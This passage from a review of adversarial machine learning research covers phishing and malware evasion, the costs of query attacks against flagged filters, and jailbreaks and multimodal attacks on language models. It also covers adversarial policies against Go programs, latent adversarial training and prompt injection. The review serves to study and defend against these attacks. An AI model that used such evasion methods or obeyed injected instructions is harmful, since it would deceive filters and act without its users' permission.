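Even where the argument holds, it shows only that a secure model must be robust inside the ball, not that training on the ball is a useful step towards security. Mądry's MNIST network was the most robust of its time inside its ball, yet its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer's group altered only the background of the digits. Robustness inside the ball does little good if an attacker can fool the model with changes outside it, and training for it also reduces ordinary accuracy to some extent.

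Researchers therefore need to test in each field whether the norm ball is a useful first step. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ran this test for text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Realistic attacks in these fields take a lot of computation to generate, and training on unrealistic ones would reduce it. The study found that this can work as well as training on realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

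Kannan and colleagues made no strong claim of this kind for their own defence. They wrote that realistic attackers would probably use methods that are hard to describe with norm balls, and that they chose the ball because it makes benchmarks easier. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a reader's commentary on Gilmer's paper, suggests that the ball is popular for much the same reason, since it fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of the application.

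### What spammers, malware authors and phishers do

Spammers have long evaded text filters by putting their advertisements in images. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example, and Gilmer's group use it to show how little the norm ball has in common with such attacks. The spammer composed the whole image to avoid detection, so there was no harmless original image to measure a distance from.

Malware authors work similarly. Some of their viruses encrypt the harmful part and change the decryption code with every copy. Raff and colleagues add that anyone can get "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents well enough to evade modern antivirus software. An attacker who did want to optimise against a detector could do so without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as trying random changes and keeping the best.

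The most detailed evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals set up copies of well-known websites to steal passwords. Some detectors check whether a page looks like a familiar brand's site, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* A page that leaves out the brand's logo can defeat a detector that relies on logos.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small number of the others more closely and found simple tricks that criminals have used for decades, but no sign that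 anyone had computed a gradient.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, since a commercial detector had trouble with these pages. It is weaker evidence that attackers use nothing more advanced, because a page reached the experts only if the detector was unsure about it. If an attacker had followed Biggio and Roli's advice and pushed the score as far as possible towards "harmless", the detector would have been confident and the experts would not have seen the page.

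The sample size also limits the conclusion, since the project published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random sample and an expert could always recognise a gradient attack, finding none among 100 would only make it unlikely that the true share is above 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can be expected to supply, and ask for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact.

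### What an attack costs

Cost is another reason to think that gradient attacks are rare. A criminal will use the cheapest method that works, and the mathematics may be the smallest part of the cost of a gradient attack. Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, said the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

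A 2021 contest gave some idea of what skilled people do when they have a choice. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so saving queries seems to have taken time. A criminal might well prefer to finish sooner, even if that took more queries.

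Research papers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

Attackers also find it harder to learn from each query to a real system. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks that depend on volume, such as repeated queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which layer flagged the spam, or even that a model was involved.

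Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, built this problem into the way they measure attacks. A site that filters out pornography won't mind if a user uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may close the account after a few uploads that the filter flags. They therefore propose the cost

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

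where Q counts queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. Earlier attacks kept only the total low. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested several of them, at least half of the queries in each were ones that a filter would have flagged.

The remedy is to spend more harmless queries to avoid harmful ones. Many attacks repeatedly look for the point where the model's answer changes on the line between a banned picture and a permitted one. Suppose the attacker wants to locate that point to within a thousandth of the line:

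- Halving the interval each time takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged.
- Walking from the permitted end in small steps takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last one is flagged.

If an ordinary query carries a penalty of 1 and a flag a penalty of 1,000, the total penalty is about 5,010 for halving and 1,500 for walking. If the penalty for a flag is only 10, the totals are 60 for halving and 510 for walking.

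Attacks redesigned along these lines triggered fewer flags, and one of them got past a commercial filter for explicit images. Flagging queries therefore makes a query attack harder but doesn't rule it out. L2 attacks needed many more extra queries than the others, so redesigning them makes sense only if the attacker would make roughly 1,000 ordinary queries to avoid one flag. All these attacks still searched for small perturbations, but someone who only wants to get an explicit picture onto a website doesn't need the perturbation to be small.

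### Surveys and recorded incidents

Companies might know about attacks that researchers never see. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning which attacks they had encountered and which they worried about. No characteristic of an organisation predicted whether it had encountered any. Organisations that had encountered threats, or expected to become a target, had put more defences in place. Respondents who already knew something about machine-learning security saw the threats differently, so the answers partly reflect what respondents had read.

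Surveys can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and many organisations are poorly equipped to notice them. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which had no tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Raff and colleagues add that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse presented survey results at a research seminar in July 2022, and the title of her talk quoted practitioners' response to the idea of securing their models: "Why do so?" Several attendees from industry said that real attackers guess.

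Public records have a similar gap, since a case enters them only after someone has discovered it, understood it and decided to publish. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Raff's group reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks in 2025, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Five of the eight involved fooling a model with an input:

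| Target | Who did it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus product | Outsiders who told the company | Added text from the product's own list of trusted files to malware |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders who told the company | Trained a copy using data that the filter left in emails, then attacked the copy |
| A face-recognition model | Academics | Wore a hat with a printed patch |
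| A speaker-verification system | Academics | Played a computed sound while speaking |
| A Chinese government tax system | Criminals | Used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check |

Only the tax fraud was a crime, and it brought in $77 million. The criminals used fake video to impersonate people, not small perturbations. The attack on Proofpoint is closer to the research literature because it used a substitute model. Raff and colleagues nevertheless consider the risk low, since other parts of the filter still worked.

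Raff's group left out cases that people carried out by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. This should have favoured technically advanced attacks, yet none of the eight cases involved a criminal who used a norm-bounded perturbation. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common such attacks are, and they could not include a successful attack that nobody noticed. *A No-Defense Defense* says in 2026 that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients, but it takes this from earlier work by Apruzzese and others and reports no new search.

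*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) concludes that unsophisticated attacks are more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. For many of the cases they reviewed, Raff and colleagues recommend measures that leave the model alone. The tax office could have required people to register in person and then issued them with a cryptographic key. Companies could retrain their models every few months, so that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. Or they could have experts recheck a random sample of the model's decisions, which would also provide an estimate of p, a term in the break-even formula that hardly anyone has measured.

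Raff and colleagues see two situations in which a robust model is worth its drawbacks. The first is after a break-in, when thieves may already have the model or its training data. The second is when a company has to give the model to its customers, as antivirus makers do, because an attacker can then study it directly. In both, the attacker has close to the white-box access that the norm-ball threat model assumes. Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker knows less. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded with imperfect knowledge of the target, compared with 100% of white-box attacks.

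They expect that as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Governments, banks and firms whose models are built into other companies' products should start sooner, because their attackers have more money or more to gain.

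## Language models and game players, where the ball fits poorly

An image classifier gives each picture one label. Much of the research on adversarial attacks has since moved to language models, which take in and produce free text, and other researchers have attacked programs that play games. In both cases it is hard to define a small change to the input, or to say why an attacker should have to make one.

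### Why text has no natural ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't be changed by a small amount, as a shade of grey can. The closest equivalent to a norm is the number of edits, which is similar to L0. Changing "This medicine is safe for children" to "This medicine is unsafe for children" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while "Kids can take the drug without risk" keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word. Any ball around the original sentence that includes the harmless rewording therefore also includes the reversal, which is the same problem L2 had with handwritten digits.

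*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes many text attacks that edit characters, words or tokens, and complains that researchers study them separately for each application. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to give a general definition:

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f)=1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\text{Risk}(a,f).$$

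Like robust accuracy, this is one minus a worst case. But someone must decide which attacks belong to the admissible family 𝔄 and how to scale the risk from 0 to 1. For image classifiers, the norm, the budget and the copied label determined both.

The best-known attack on a language model is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Its writer has no original prompt to stay close to. Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues explain why image attacks are different in a 2025 position paper, since retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it is not an interesting attack, and researchers needed a limit on changes to exclude it. Jailbreaks don't need that limit, because instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt.

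This also removes Goodfellow's reason for using the ball. The same requirement applies to every prompt, so there are no labels to copy. The difficulty is now in deciding whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, which may be inaccurate or vulnerable to attack itself. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

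### Text attacks that failed and image attacks that worked

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two of the best automated text attacks of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, even when they could choose 30 tokens freely.

The attacks on Vicuna may have failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers tested the attacks on puzzles that they had already solved by brute force on a smaller model, GPT-2. The better attack solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ sequences, and gradients are a poor guide to which sequence to try next. The researchers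 conjectured that better text attacks would succeed. A year later, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) cited adaptive attacks that worked nearly every time on widely used models.

Multimodal models, which also accept pictures, were much easier to attack. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the text. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so projected gradient descent works as it does on a classifier. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made three open-source systems produce chosen toxic phrases in every trial. The average L2 change was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. Spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel picture with values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.86 shifts each value by about half a brightness step.

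They had set no meaningful limit on the size of the change, and the attack started from random static, which has no content to preserve. They saw no inherent reason to keep the change small and reported its size only to show how easy the attack was. Szegedy's group had likewise used distance to measure the model's sensitivity.

### Robust image encoders

For some uses of multimodal models, the old ball still makes sense. A faint perturbation shouldn't change the caption of a photograph. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the attack as

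$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,p\big),$$

where x is the picture, p the text prompt and y the correct answer, one token at a time. This is Mądry's inner problem with the loss added up over a sentence. They test at the familiar budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

Earlier defences retrained only the image encoder, usually a standard one called CLIP, and kept its outputs close to the originals so that existing language models could still use them. For example, *Robust CLIP* (2024) measured how far an attack at 4/255 shifts the encoder's output, and retraining reduced that shift from 903.8 to 81.9. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They took encoders from the project whose ImageNet model scored 71.0% under AutoAttack and trained the rest of the multimodal model to work with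 them.

Under strong attacks, this defence scored an average of 28 points higher than the earlier defences on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, and 11.7% higher in accuracy on questions about pictures. Adversarial training of the whole system added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in accuracy. But the same training made a system with an ordinary encoder perform worse, both with and without an attack.

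In one test, applying random transformations to the picture also made an undefended system about as robust as the trained ones. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system would resist an attack designed to account for them.

The robust systems produced much less toxic text when a perturbed picture accompanied a harmful request, although nobody had trained them for this. However, a user who wants a forbidden answer can upload any picture. Lower toxicity at a given perturbation budget shows only that this user needs a larger change, and some picture may still work. The budget matters more when a third party hides the perturbation in a picture that an honest user passes to the model.

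### Opponents limited only by the rules

Research on game-playing programs had mostly perturbed what the programs observe. One such attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, added two moves to the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that the altered history implies KataGo itself chose a poor move, and that an attacker who could force its moves could simply make it resign.

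The researchers' own attacker plays as KataGo's opponent and can only place stones or pass. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The first version caused KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

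The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to beat the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. (The second test used KataGo without the added rule.)

Training a better Go player to beat a Go program would be as uninteresting as fooling an image classifier by swapping the cat for a dog. Wang and colleagues rule this out with a circular set of results. Their adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

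Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that robustness has no obvious meaning in Go, unlike in image classification with a ball. They offer three definitions:

- The program does not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid.
- Training an adversary that beats it takes a lot of compute.
- The program can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer during the game.

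They then tested three defences, each time by training new adversaries:

| Defence | Positions the defended program examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, after more practice (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
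| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary in the third row won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the defended program examined 4,096 positions. With modest search, each retrained version usually beat every adversary it had already faced. But it then lost to a variation of the attack that looks much the same to people, who can teach beginners to avoid the trap.

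In Go, adversarial training failed to cover attacks it had not seen, even though Go ought to be an easy case. The legal moves are few, winning is clearly defined, and Tseng and colleagues see no basic conflict between playing well and playing robustly, unlike the conflict that Tsipras's group constructed for classifiers. The choice of a norm ball therefore can't be the only reason that adversarial training protected so narrowly in the image experiments.

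Finding new attacks was the slow part of the nine rounds and took 18 times as much compute as the defence. As one remedy, Tseng and colleagues suggest attacking the network's internal numbers instead of its inputs.

### A ball around the embeddings

Text is discrete, but a language model's first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues put a ball there. For a harmful prompt x, the attacker may add a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token, with an L2 length of at most ε. It looks for the perturbation δ* that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely. Training then solves

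$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\Big].$$

Here E(x) is the list of embeddings and y is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the last keeps the model useful on ordinary requests x_u with good answers y_u.

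The method needed 299 times less computation than R2D2, which trains on attacks made of real tokens. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with the method, compared with 40% against one trained with R2D2. Fine-tuning a different model without perturbations did not make it robust. A larger ε made models more robust but less useful.

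Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a token attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would get from only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) measured how the training affected six models' resistance to attack and their usefulness, using a radius of 0.05 for all six. "Token search" below is GCG, an automated attack that adds tokens to the request, and "rewriting" is the attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's, adjusted for length.

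| Model | Token search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

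Attacks became less successful on every model, but the drawbacks were serious. Mistral's low attack rates are unimpressive because its ordinary answers had become so poor. These models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

### What the radius means inside a model

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 times that length apart. The ball around a token therefore probably contains no other token, and the ball around a prompt probably contains no other text that anyone could type.

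A model that fails inside this ball can therefore still be secure against a user who only types, because that user can't reach the other points in the ball. Someone who has the model's weights can reach them. Training on this ball protects against typed prompts only if the robustness extends beyond the ball. It hardly did on MNIST, so it is surprising that it does for language models.

Fu and Wang offer a first theory. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from N worked examples. At test time, an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ each. Training had perturbed their embeddings by up to ε. The expected worst-case error is then at most

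$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. For a given matrix, a larger ε makes the first term smaller.

The formula only bounds the error, and its second term doesn't shrink with ε. The theory also assumes that the attacker moves points in a continuous space, so it leaves out the discreteness of text, which is what needs explaining. The formula does show that ε has no meaning on its own, since doubling ε and every σᵢ leaves the first term unchanged.

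The theory suggests penalising uneven singular values. With this penalty, Vicuna's usefulness rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but attacks on it became somewhat more successful. Llama-3.1's usefulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Making the penalty five times stronger had no consistent effect.

Latent adversarial training moves the ball deeper into the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as early layers f followed by later layers g. The attacker adds δ between them to get the harmful answer ỹ, and training lowers the loss on the safe answer y:

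$$\min_\theta\; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

They hoped that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so that one perturbation stands for many different prompts. They attacked four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit on the perturbation at each layer.

On Llama-3-8B, they combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. The highest success rate among their six attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still get round the defence with prompts they found by hand. They also warn that, for some attacks, most of the successes their automatic judge counted may have been false positives.

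They chose the radius by trying several values and keeping one that worked well. Later papers set it differently. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 on other models and layers. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), set the limit as a fixed proportion of the activations' size. They also tried allowing larger changes in units that normally vary more, which made little difference. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses a latent ball to make answers depend less on how a question is worded. In all of these papers, the radius is a training setting, like the learning rate, and doesn't describe what an attacker can do.

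The newest criticism concerns the direction of the perturbation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods use one perturbation at a time and aim it at one kind of harmful answer, usually plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful role-play, code and answers in other languages. Making the perturbation longer would not add this variety.

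They therefore train several perturbations of the same length together and maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the resulting shifts in a deeper layer. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction score 1.41, while two at right angles score 2, so the method favours perturbations with different effects. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards, on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

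### A precise target or a realistic one

Rando and colleagues think progress in the field has become harder. They call robustness in the ball necessary but not sufficient for security, and value it because it let researchers compare methods and search for the worst case automatically. For jailbreaks, people still find better attacks by hand than programs do. Companies change their models without notice, so others can't repeat the tests. A defence can look good because it resembles the judge that scores it. Newer models do seem harder to attack, but they may just fail less often on average, without improving in the worst case.

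They also describe the opposing view, that the field has finally moved beyond toy problems. Researchers could have defined a ball-like limit for text, such as a maximum number of added tokens, but mostly chose not to. Some theoretical work does use such a limit. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result that training on added text of one length can protect against added text that is quadratically longer.

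There is good evidence that training a model toward a precise but wrong target can make it worse even as its score improves. In tests by Kang's group, training on an overly large ball raised L∞ scores but lowered scores on unfamiliar attacks. Certified digit classifiers kept the original label even when the image had changed enough that people saw a different digit.

But the researchers could demonstrate these failures because the claims were exact. Anyone can draw a digit within a certificate's limit and ask people what it is. The claim that a chatbot resists jailbreaks is much harder to refute, because its developer can say that the new prompt doesn't count or that the answer wasn't harmful. Rando's group are right about this problem. A wrong target is most harmful when the same ball is used for training and testing, as it was on the image leaderboards. The embedding work avoids this by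 training in a ball but measuring the success of typed attacks.

In Go, a target can be precise and realistic without a norm, because the result of a game is clear and compute measures the attacker's effort. Progress has been slow, but its pace is easy to see. Among attacks on language models, prompt injection comes closest to having such a target. In this attack, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI assistant reads for its user, such as an email. The attacker can write almost anything, but Rando and colleagues note that success is often easy to measure, for example by checking whether the assistant sent an email without permission.
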